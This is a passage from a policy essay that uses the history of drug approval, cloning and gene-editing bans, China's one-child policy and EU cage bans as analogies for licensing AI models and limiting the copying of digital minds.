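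In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic. The company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

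Selling a poisonous medicine was legal. The FDA could seize this one only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. If the label had said "solution", officials would have had no authority to recover it. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists went through sales slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen. With help from state and local officials, they recovered 234 of the 240 gallons.

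The deaths got the stalled bill through Congress and led legislators to add a section requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the act in June 1938. The requirement was still weaker than true licensing, because an application took effect automatically unless the FDA rejected it within sixty days. Companies could also send unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, with almost no supervision.

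### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly out of concern about prices. As Peltzman (1973) summarizes the complaint in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a company could patent a minor variant of an existing drug, promote it to doctors with exaggerated claims, and charge far more than it was worth. By the time doctors found out, the company would have newer products to sell. Kefauver's bill was partly meant to lower prices, but it did not win enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

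Thalidomide was a sedative that women in Europe, Canada and elsewhere took for morning sickness. Thousands of their children were born with shortened or missing limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it in the United States because the evidence of its safety was mostly anecdotal. But its American manufacturer had already used the testing exemption to send more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), counts ten deformed babies whose mothers took American tablets in the first three months of pregnancy. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* puts the number of affected births at seventeen.

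According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide's effects in July 1962 to revive his bill. In October both houses unanimously passed a revised version, which dropped most of the price provisions but kept the idea that a company should have to prove its drug works.

That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was unsafe rather than ineffective, and which the FDA had kept off the market under the existing law. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped thalidomide from being sold. They may be right about the approval decision, but FDA officials had also drafted provisions for the revised bill that dealt with what went wrong in America. In 1960 a doctor had no legal duty to tell a patient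 that the tablets were experimental. Under the new provisions, companies had to submit animal results and a plan before testing a drug on people, and those people had to give their consent.

### How often disasters lead to laws

An FDA history says that 1938 was neither the first nor the last time Congress sent a president a public health bill only after a disaster. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 act, scholars commonly say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Its examples include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which eased the passage of the 1906 act, and the gas leak at Bhopal in India.

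This observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it starts from the laws. Disasters are common, so anyone who picks a law and searches the preceding years will probably find one. To estimate how likely a disaster is to produce a law, a researcher would have to start with a list of disasters, including those that led to no law. Such a list is hard to make because people tend to forget disasters that changed nothing.

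The American drug market of the 1930s gives a rough idea of what might be on the list. After the elixir deaths, the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, named other medicines that had recently done serious harm. Dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people for years, cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage, and thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned patients. Congress had the reform bill before it for much of this time, but none of these cases led it to pass the bill. The elixir deaths did, within about nine months. The elixir had killed more than 100 people in two months, many of them children, and a single company's product was to blame. The other medicines harmed people more slowly, and their victims were scattered.

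Five products are far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the type of harm matters as much as the amount. If so, a sudden accident with identifiable victims would be much more likely to trigger legislation than a gradual loss of wages or entry-level jobs to AI.

Kefauver's success also suggests that the law passed after a disaster depends heavily on which bill has already been drafted. A scandal about safety led to a requirement to prove efficacy because Kefauver's bill already contained one. Waiting to legislate on AI is therefore less risky if somebody has a good draft ready.

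### How approval works

The 1962 amendments moved the burden of proof to the company. Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing for sixty days, so delay favoured the company. Since 1962, the company has had to persuade the FDA to approve a drug before selling it.

In the sequence Seidman describes, a company first studies a new substance in the laboratory and in animals. It then files the results and a detailed plan for human trials with the FDA, and may begin the trials only once the agency has accepted the plan. After the trials, it applies for approval to sell the drug. The application must show that the drug is safe and offer "substantial evidence" that it does what the company claims. That evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. In a controlled study, researchers compare patients who receive the drug with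 similar patients who do not. Testimonials from doctors, which made up much of the evidence before 1962, are no longer enough.

The paperwork grew accordingly. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

If a company sells a drug without approval, the FDA can seize the stock and ask a court for an injunction. The 1962 amendments also made the agency review the effectiveness of drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. But approval is nearly all or nothing, because doctors can prescribe a drug much as they like once it is on the market.

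### Fewer new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman built a model from data for 1948 to 1962. He assumed that the size of the market determines how many drug formulas companies want to have available, and that each year they introduce enough new ones to close part of the gap between that number and the number they already have. He estimated that they close about two-thirds of the gap each year. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed all of the difference to the amendments.

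He then estimated the effect on patients. They saved roughly $100 million a year by not buying ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million more because less competition raised the price of existing drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

FDA officials replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962. This was true, but Peltzman's model already accounted for it. They also said that the number of really important new drugs had stayed steady. That claim is hard to check because experts disagree about which drugs are important, but most academic lists show a decline.

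Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a better criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman's model covered only demand, so it would count anything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. For example, chemists might have run out of easy discoveries. Thalidomide itself might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and better toxicology might have led companies to run more expensive tests even if the law hadn't required them.

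All of these would have affected Britain too, and Britain did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Grabowski and his co-authors therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so a large part of the American decline had nothing to do with the amendments. But even using assumptions chosen to understate the law's effect, they concluded that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

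Peltzman probably overstated the effect, then, but the rule was still very expensive.

### Why the rule lasted

Foreign competition did not weaken the American rule, although Bostrom's competition prediction implies that it should have weakened a rule this costly. This is largely because the rule applies to any drug sold in the United States, wherever it was developed. A British company that wanted American customers had to meet the same requirements as its American rivals. Peltzman noted that most new British drugs came from companies with substantial sales in the United States, so the amendments probably discouraged some British research as well. In the 1970s, American companies did more of their research abroad and introduced more of their discoveries in Britain first. But Britain was tightening its own rules. In 1963 it created a committee to review the safety of drugs before sale, and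 in 1971 it began to require proof of efficacy, so the gap between the two countries narrowed without the United States relaxing its rules.

Domestic politics also protected the rule. The public can identify a child injured by a drug, but not a patient who would have lived if a company had developed some other drug. When Peltzman appeared before Senator Gaylord Nelson's subcommittee, Nelson demanded that he name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman answered that many of the missing drugs had never been developed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could find no congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count.

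In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the agency's strength to its reputation. Kelsey's refusal made the FDA famous, and the public came to expect its protection. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of the book, says Carpenter carefully documents how FDA officials used opportunities to expand their influence over companies and doctors. Such a reputation also makes repeal dangerous for politicians, since whoever weakened the agency would take the blame for the next drug disaster.

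Established companies have reasons to accept the barrier. A rival must pay for trials before competing with an approved drug, which helps keep prices up. Marvel made a similar argument about steam mills and the Factory Act. Peltzman also raised the possibility that official certification increases demand by more than the cost of compliance, because a company's own praise of its drug is not very credible. His data did not suggest that this had happened overall, but it could still be true for the companies whose drugs are approved.

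The system also survived by adapting. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff blamed one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and America and argued that American patients were losing out. The agency began removing bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell told the Senate that it had improved markedly.

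AIDS produced stronger pressure, because the people waiting for drugs were now visible and organized. Activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and faster routes to approval followed. A 1992 law also led to target times for reviews. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of the products had used at least one expedited route or special designation. Since 1992, more than one in ten new drugs have won accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect sign of benefit such as a laboratory measurement. Critics of delay can also cite *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economic paper, which estimates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

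In 2026 a company still needs the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, so the rule easily passes the twenty-year test. But the rule has become more flexible since 1970, and many drugs now reach patients on evidence that probably would not have satisfied officials then. Someone who thinks the original standard was right could fairly call this erosion.

### A licence for AI models

Several people have proposed a similar system for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed design, based mainly on aircraft certification, that would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The developer would need permission before training. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the results were satisfactory, the regulator would issue a document stating how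 the developer could deploy the model and which safety measures had to continue afterwards.

The practical case for licensing frontier AI models is fairly strong. Governments would have few developers to inspect, and those developers know far more about their models than governments do. Requiring a licence would give them a reason to reveal what they know, just as the 1962 amendments made drug companies produce trials. The newer audit laws for frontier developers do not go this far, because an auditor can criticize a model but cannot keep it off the market.

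Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), doubted that drug-style approval would transfer easily to AI. One difficulty is that an approved pill contains the same compound years later, but a developer can retrain a released model or connect it to new tools within weeks. A regulator could require fresh approval only for large changes, but delay would then become a serious problem. By the rough estimates that Grabowski and colleagues used, the FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to twenty-seven months after 1967. If AI approvals took that long, developers would often have replaced a model before it was approved.

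Models also have many uses. A trial tests a drug against a particular condition, while the same model may write software, advise patients and negotiate contracts. Regulators could test for a short list of dangers, such as help with making weapons, and let customers judge whether the model is useful. This would be closer to the 1938 act than to the 1962 amendments. But safety is hard to judge without considering benefits. George Larrick, a former FDA commissioner, testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of "safety" would have taken insulin off the market.

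Copying is the hardest of these problems. In 1937 inspectors knew there were 240 gallons of the elixir, so they could tell when they had nearly all of it. If somebody publishes or steals a trained model's file, nobody can know how many copies exist, and a recall is nearly useless. *Certified Safe* would therefore require security measures from the start of training. It also recommends research into detecting large-scale computing, since a developer could otherwise train a model without applying for approval.

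The same design accounts for the possibility that a developer might use an unapproved model inside its own company. All of the American thalidomide tablets went out under an exemption for testing, and a licence that applied only to sales of AI models would leave a similar gap.

Competition would also be harder to contain than it was for drugs. The United States could require a licence for any model sold to Americans, including foreign ones. But a factory abroad could still use an unlicensed model to design and run its production, then sell cheaper goods to Americans. AI might also determine how fast a whole economy grows, which drugs rarely do.

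Even a licence that worked would address only part of Hanson's scenario. Drug approval limits the kinds of drug on sale, but not the number of pills. An AI licence would likewise limit the kinds of model on sale, but the owner of an approved model could run a billion copies. The licence would not keep human wages up unless it left too few suppliers to compete on price. Testing whether a model is safe for its users also would not show how companies treat the model. The 1962 amendments protected the people on whom companies tested their drugs, but those people could refuse, sue and vote.

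## Limits on making people: cloning, gene editing and birth quotas

An approval system for AI could limit which models companies run, but not how many copies they make. Stopping the population growth in Hanson's scenario would take a law that caps the number of minds or makes somebody pay for each new one. States have some experience restricting human reproduction. Many ban cloning a person or editing the genes of a future child, and for thirty-five years China limited how many children couples could have.

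### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose 100 minds share an income of 1,000 units equally, so each gets ten. One of them copies itself once a year, and so does every copy, so after ten years there are 1,024 of them. With the other 99, that makes 1,123 minds, and an equal share is about 0.89 units. The 99 have lost more than nine-tenths of their income without doing anything, and the mind that copied itself and its copies together collect 91% of the total.

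Now suppose that copies have no claim on the common income and must live on their parent's share. The other 99 still get ten units each, however often the hundredth copies itself. The original and its copies, 1,024 in all, split ten units and get just under 0.01 each, so the original has a good reason to stop copying early.

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) warned that if a welfare state treated digital minds and humans alike, fast copying could quickly use up the money for a basic income. Equal payments would then fall below what a human needs to live. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most would be even worse for humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life when used for digital minds.

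Human populations can also outgrow a fixed income, but this takes generations. In 2015, readers of *Superintelligence* could treat fast copying as a distant problem. But *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that experts expected whoever first makes digital minds to run thousands to millions of copies fairly quickly, since training the first one is the expensive part.

### Making parents pay

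A commenter on Grace's post in *Superintelligence 18* suggested the second rule. Anyone could make as many copies as they liked, but each family of copies would have to support its own members. Someone replied that this is what happens anyway in a simple market economy.

The reply is right, and it means the rule would do little for wages. A copy that earns its own running costs needs nothing from its parent, so the rule would not stop competition from driving wages down to those costs. It would protect minds and humans with income besides wages from their neighbours' copying, but those who live on their wages would be no better off than in Hanson's scenario.

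Another commenter proposed changing who the law counts as a person. A "citizen unit" could be one individual or a billion copies descended from one, and either would have the same fixed number of votes and the same basic income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy. A unit's members could organize themselves however they liked, and would have to choose between running many copies and running a few faster. Under this rule the line of 1,024 would have 1% of the votes, rather than the 91% it would have if every mind could vote.

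This handles elections well, but most individuals could still be very poor. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that most of the population would live in the families that had copied themselves most. In the example, every family would have an equal income, but 91% of all minds would belong to one family and live on about 0.01 units each.

Shulman and Bostrom asked what rules humans would accept for themselves. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, they thought societies would probably restrict this, since a few people who made children they couldn't support would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond to cover a child's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argued that if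 such rules would be fair to humans with these abilities, similar rules may be fair to digital minds.

A bond could make short-lived copies much more expensive. At $2 an hour, a copy costs $48 to run for a day and about $175,000 to run for ten years. An employer who had to set aside ten years' running costs for every copy could not cheaply make a thousand workers each morning and delete them at night. But the bond would have to be non-refundable on deletion, because a refund would give employers a reason to delete copies.

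Unlike bonds or family accounts, permits would limit the supply of workers directly, so they could hold wages above the cost of the machines. If a mind earns $15 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, a permit to make one more is worth up to $13 for every hour the new mind works. Companies would therefore spend heavily to get more permits or to find ways to do without them.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively proposed further rules. They wrote that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their production or give up one person, one vote. They also suggested limiting reproduction to prevent the creation of minds that would have bad lives, since a company that makes minds for profit may lack a parent's instincts. Copies made illegally might get less political power than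 similar minds made lawfully, so that nobody would gain by making them.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic. The objection is strongest for rules that depend on counting persons. A vote or a permit for each mind makes sense only if officials can tell where one mind stops and another begins, and software that splits, merges and shares memories may not divide into separate minds.

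### Copies that grow apart

Even copies of a human mind are hard to count. An exact copy made this morning may be happy to let its original vote on its behalf. After twenty years in a different job, it might disagree with the original about almost everything. A participant in the 2015 discussion observed that copies fall on a continuum, from exact duplicates to something more like a child. A law that lets families delete their own members but forbids killing outsiders needs a line somewhere on that continuum.

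The inventor of citizen units suggested letting copies that had changed enough apply for a kind of divorce. The state would set a yearly quota for new families based on economic growth. Applicants beyond the quota could stay in their current families or wait in storage for a place. A family might also have a right to split in two every so many years, or a member might move to another family that wanted it.

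These rules control the number of families, but an abused copy might have to wait years for a place that would let it leave. The proposal included an agency like child protective services, but a critic asked what it could do if families may lawfully delete their members. A family that threatened to delete a copy would then be threatening something legal. One participant thought a copy had little right to complain of oppression by its near-twin, since it would probably have done the same. This is a poor defence, because people do not normally lose their protection against a crime because they might have committed it themselves.

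### If one in a hundred evades the rule

Suppose a government bans copying altogether, and 99 of every 100 minds obey. The remaining one secretly copies itself, and its line keeps doubling while the number of other minds stays the same. After six doublings the line has 64 members and is 39% of the population. After seven it has 128 and is the majority. The government has seven years to notice if the line doubles once a year, but only a week if it doubles once a day.

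Small-scale evasion would change the population much more slowly. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* imagined that 99% of people make one copy a year and the other 1% average 1.1. The second group would eventually make up most of the population, but it would need about 94 years to reach half. Inspectors who missed small violations would have decades to correct them, so a workable law could concentrate on fast growth, which needs a lot of hardware and is probably easier to detect.

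Bostrom and Shulman concluded that society would need to govern what happens on any computer able to hold a digital mind, including privately owned ones. They suggested that a digital inspector could search a machine, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. This might protect privacy, but it would still require access to every relevant machine in every country. They also warned against a conscientious country or company adopting rules so burdensome that it falls behind, and preferred that several act together.

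Hanson objects to the aim of limiting reproduction as well as the means. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he argues that today's dominant culture is drifting towards failure, with falling birth rates and eventually a long pause in innovation. He hopes that large populations of competing digital minds would restore the selection pressure that keeps cultures healthy. Strong limits on reproduction would remove that pressure, and he doubts governments could manage the result well. Someone could accept his diagnosis and still reject his remedy, because a culture can spread successfully without being good for its members.

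### The cloning treaty that failed

Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Scientists removed the nucleus from an egg, replaced it with the nucleus of a body cell, and implanted the resulting embryo in a ewe. It took 277 attempts to get one lamb. An obvious use of the method was to clone people, which is called reproductive cloning. In therapeutic cloning, researchers instead take stem cells from the embryo, hoping to grow matching tissue for patients. This destroys the embryo, so people who believe that human life begins at fertilization object to it.

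In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. All 191 member states agreed that it should be banned, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN sidesteps international cloning ban*, but a group led by the United States and Costa Rica wanted the same treaty to ban therapeutic cloning too. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, explains that neither side could give way because one feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of therapeutic cloning, while the other wanted the research and could not sign a total ban.

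After four years, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each government can decide what that covers. The United Nations recorded 84 votes in favour, 34 against and 37 abstentions. China, India and France voted against it, although their delegates said they opposed reproductive cloning. Singapore's delegate complained that the initiative had been hijacked, while Costa Rica's blamed a small group of states that had rejected any mention of human life.

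UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, then tried to revive the idea. Its working group recommended a treaty in 2008, withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and made it again in 2010. Germany now thought a treaty premature, and a committee member asked why it had considered one timely in 2001. UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011. Its members became more supportive of a ban in 2015 but made no practical progress. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, a 2026 review, confirms that there is still no binding worldwide treaty.

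National laws restricted cloning instead. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) surveyed thirty countries in *Variations and voids* and found that all but seven had passed legislation on cloning. They warned that those seven might still regulate it by other means. The United States never passed a federal ban. The House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate divided over therapeutic cloning, much as the United Nations did. Several states passed their own bans, and the FDA claimed authority over any attempt at human cloning.

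Many of the laws in this patchwork mention only the technique that produced Dolly, so a newer method might fall outside them. Still, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. A company called Clonaid announced one in 2002 but never produced any evidence. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018 using a version of the Dolly method, so technical difficulty is probably not the only reason there are no known human clones.

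The bans easily meet the twenty-year standard for lasting, but they barely test Bostrom's prediction about competition, because a country gives up almost nothing by forbidding reproductive cloning. Therapeutic cloning promised medical advances and perhaps an industry, and Britain, China and other countries refused to let a treaty restrict it. Moral disagreement explains some of that refusal, but it is hard to say how much came from fear of falling behind other countries.

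### He Jiankui and the law on gene editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Changes to an early embryo's genes can pass to later generations, so lawyers and scientists call this heritable editing.

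Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting such embryos but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence, an offence under Article 336 of the Criminal Law, and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then changed its law. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes a new article of the Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, under which research on human genes and embryos must not endanger health or violate ethics. A criminal law amendment in force since March 2021 made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

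The scandal led the Chinese state to act within about two years, though nobody had died and the girls had no way to complain. But it acted only after they were born. The guidelines had not stopped a determined scientist, and officials do not seem to have known what he was doing until the news broke.

Scientists were less united than the outcry implied. The organizers of a summit in Hong Kong that month judged heritable editing too risky for now but thought it was time to define a responsible route to clinical trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Other prominent researchers called for a moratorium.

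Baylis and colleagues (2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibit heritable editing (*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*). Five of those allow for possible exceptions, and no country explicitly permits it (Dalhousie University, 2020). The survey counted guidelines and codes of conduct, the kind of rule that failed in China, as well as laws, so news stories overstate the finding slightly when they describe it, as they often do, as a ban by law in 70 countries. Much of the legislation is also older than the technology and does not mention gene editing (*Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*), so a court would have to decide whether it applies.

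### Companies testing the limits

Laboratory research is much less restricted. More than half of the countries in the survey (56) had no policy on editing embryos that researchers do not intend to implant. Several American companies now work on embryo editing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* lists three that had considered taking edited embryos as far as pregnancy: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

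In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie shows a reporter frozen embryos donated by couples with serious inherited diseases in their families. Her scientists take stem cells from the embryos and test which editing tools can correct the defects. Making a gene-edited baby is illegal in the United States, but Tie wants to persuade people that the benefits outweigh the risks.

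The American ban must be renewed every year. A clinic would need the FDA's permission for a trial, and since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to forbid the agency to consider an application. Congress has renewed the rule for a decade, but opponents could end it without winning a repeal vote if they got one clause left out of a very long bill.

The technology is also improving. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and in embryos this can cause large unintended changes, including the loss of a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports two studies that used it on human embryos with unprecedented precision, though scientists warned of significant obstacles before anyone could use it safely. Amander Clark, a biologist not involved in the studies, had thought six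 years earlier that editing embryos was a non-starter, but now considers it a possibility for the future.

Shared concern about safety holds together the coalition behind a ban. In the cloning debate, Langlois found that people on both sides mostly agreed that an attempt would be unethical because it was unsafe, but disagreed about reproductive freedom and the identity of the clone. Once a procedure becomes safe, some supporters of a ban will lose their reason for it. In May 2025, three professional bodies for gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call that November in response to commercial efforts. The three bodies said the technology was not ready, which may be harder to argue by 2035.

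### China's one-child policy

Bans on cloning and gene editing restrict ways of making people that almost nobody uses, but China restricted ordinary births. From the early 1970s, the government pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children, and average births per woman fell from about 5.8 in 1970 to 2.7 in 1979. In 1980 it decided that most couples should have only one child.

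Arithmetic like that of the 100 minds helped persuade China's leaders. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh describes how a group led by Song Jian, a missile scientist, projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. The group calculated correctly from a poor assumption, since births were already falling fast. Forecasts of endless copying also need their assumptions checked, because digital minds can keep doubling only while somebody supplies the hardware. Once existing machines were full, their growth would depend on how fast data centres were built.

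Officials enforced the policy through workplaces, villages and clinics. They issued birth permits, checked whether women were pregnant, and fined couples for unauthorized children, often several times a year's income. An official whose district exceeded its target could lose any chance of promotion. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions, many of them forced. Rural resistance was so strong that the government soon loosened the rules, and many provinces let rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. By the late 1990s, the local rules allowed an average of about 1.5 children per couple.

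The Chinese government says that its birth policies prevented 400 million births. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai rejected this claim in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015). They pointed out that most of the fall in China's birth rate came before 1980, and that birth rates also fell steeply in countries without such a policy. Thailand had about the same birth rate as China in 1970, and reached about two children per woman by the early 1990s with a voluntary family planning programme.

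Daniel Goodkind defended a number close to the official one in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017). He used the experience of other countries to estimate that China had 360 to 520 million fewer people in 2015 than it would have had without restrictions. Part of the disagreement is about dates, since Goodkind counted everything from 1971 and his opponents were mostly asking about the one-child rule. Stuart Gietel-Basten, Xuehui Han and Yuan Cheng tried to separate the effect of the one-child policy from that of the earlier restrictions in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (2019). They built a "synthetic China" from a weighted mix of other countries whose birth rates had matched China's before the restrictions. They estimated that the campaign of the 1970s made a large difference and the one-child policy added little.

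The result depends on which countries are included in the comparison, but a local experiment is consistent with it. Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, let rural couples have two children from 1985, and its population grew more slowly than the country's. The much harsher rule may therefore have reduced births only a little.

The policy did people great harm. In 2012 officials in Shaanxi province forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy because her family had not paid a fine. Many parents who wanted a son aborted daughters, and by 2004 there were about 121 newborn boys for every 100 girls, compared with a normal figure of about 105. Some parents hid their additional children. Around 13 million people had no household registration, many because their parents had broken the birth rules, and without it they struggled to attend school, see a doctor or travel by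 train.

China ended the one-child policy when it began to look bad for growth. The working-age population started to shrink in 2012, and the number of old people was rising quickly. China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but few couples wanted more, and annual births fell by about half between 2016 and 2023. The one-child limit ended at least ten years after leading Chinese demographers had asked for the change, partly because local governments had come to rely on the fines, which brought in roughly 20 billion yuan (over $3 billion) in 2012.

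China's one-child policy shows that a strong state can enforce a limit on reproduction for decades, against the wishes of much of its population and without a world government. But for most of that time, China's leaders believed that fewer births would make the country richer. A state that limited digital minds would expect to become poorer than its rivals, because each new mind works from its first day. Concern for growth kept the one-child policy in place and later ended it, but it would weigh against a limit on copying digital minds from the moment one was proposed.

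### Why cloning bans held, and what changes with software

The largest difference from AI is that there is little demand for cloned or gene-edited babies. A cloned baby offers its parents little that an ordinary baby does not, and no company profits from having a thousand of them. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test several embryos and implant a healthy one, so few need gene editing. The owner of a useful program, by contrast, makes money mainly by copying it.

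A human clone also needs a clinic, an egg donor, a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, and doctors who could lose their licences. Any of these people might talk, and the child is lasting evidence. He Jiankui still kept his gene-editing project from the authorities until the twins were born, so even these bans rely on people fearing they will be caught later. A copied mind needs only a computer, and deleting it can remove the evidence.

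Pregnancy and childhood also give a government time to act. A secret line of human clones that doubled every twenty-five years would take 175 years to double seven times. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a human baby, which takes nine months to make and is born helpless, with a digital copy, which is an adult from its first moment. A government that discovered an illegal digital copying operation after a year might face a population of copies larger than its own human population.

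*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes controlling copies of AI agents by restricting their access to services. An agent that creates another would have to register it, and banks, airlines and other companies would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The person responsible for the original would be liable for what an unregistered copy did. China used household registration in a similar way, and millions of people lived unregistered. The paper acknowledges that its proposal cannot stop someone from running copies of a freely published model on outside hardware, and would only reduce what those copies could get from everyone else. An unregistered copy could still write software or design products for an owner who kept it secret.

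Computing hardware is a better target for regulation than the number of minds. Copies need chips and electricity, and millions of them would need large data centers. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists bans, limits on the rate of production and monitoring requirements among the ways governments might slow growth, and suggests that capital could also become a bottleneck. A cap on chips would be cruder than a cap on minds, since better software fits more minds onto the same chip, but officials could check compliance without deciding what counts as one mind.

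If the rule failed, the state would have to decide what to do with the illegal copies. It can destroy an unapproved drug, but if the copies are persons, deleting them would be killing. Letting them stay with full rights would reward whoever made them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a middle course, giving them reduced political power, but like China's treatment of unregistered children, this puts part of the penalty on those who had no say in the offence. China gave up that penalty around the start of 2016, when it ordered officials to register everyone who had been left out.

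## Cage bans for farm animals: rules for those who cannot vote

Farmers breed laying hens to produce eggs and keep them only while the eggs are profitable. The hen's wild ancestor lays 10 to 15 eggs a year, while a commercial hen averages 266, according to G4Food's Romanian article *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini*. Producing the shells takes calcium from her bones, which makes fractures more likely. Male chicks of the same breeds don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be raised profitably for meat. Ending the practice of killing them soon after they hatch would affect around 330 million birds a year in the European Union, according to an estimate in FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*.

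Farm animals are probably the closest existing parallel to Hanson's ems, which employers would select for output, copy for a job and then delete. Hens cannot vote, strike or sue. Factory children couldn't vote either, but adult spinners expected that limiting children's hours would shorten their own. Hardly anyone gained from hens' comfort when the first cage bans passed, so those laws depended almost entirely on sympathy.

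### The European ban on barren cages

A barren battery cage is a wire cage with no nest, perch or litter. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) banned new ones from 2003 and all of them from January 2012. Farmers could still use "enriched" cages, which have a nest, litter, perches and at least 750 square centimetres per hen, compared with 550 in the last years of the barren cage. Only 600 of the 750 must be usable space, slightly less than a sheet of A4 paper. Farms with fewer than 350 hens were exempt.

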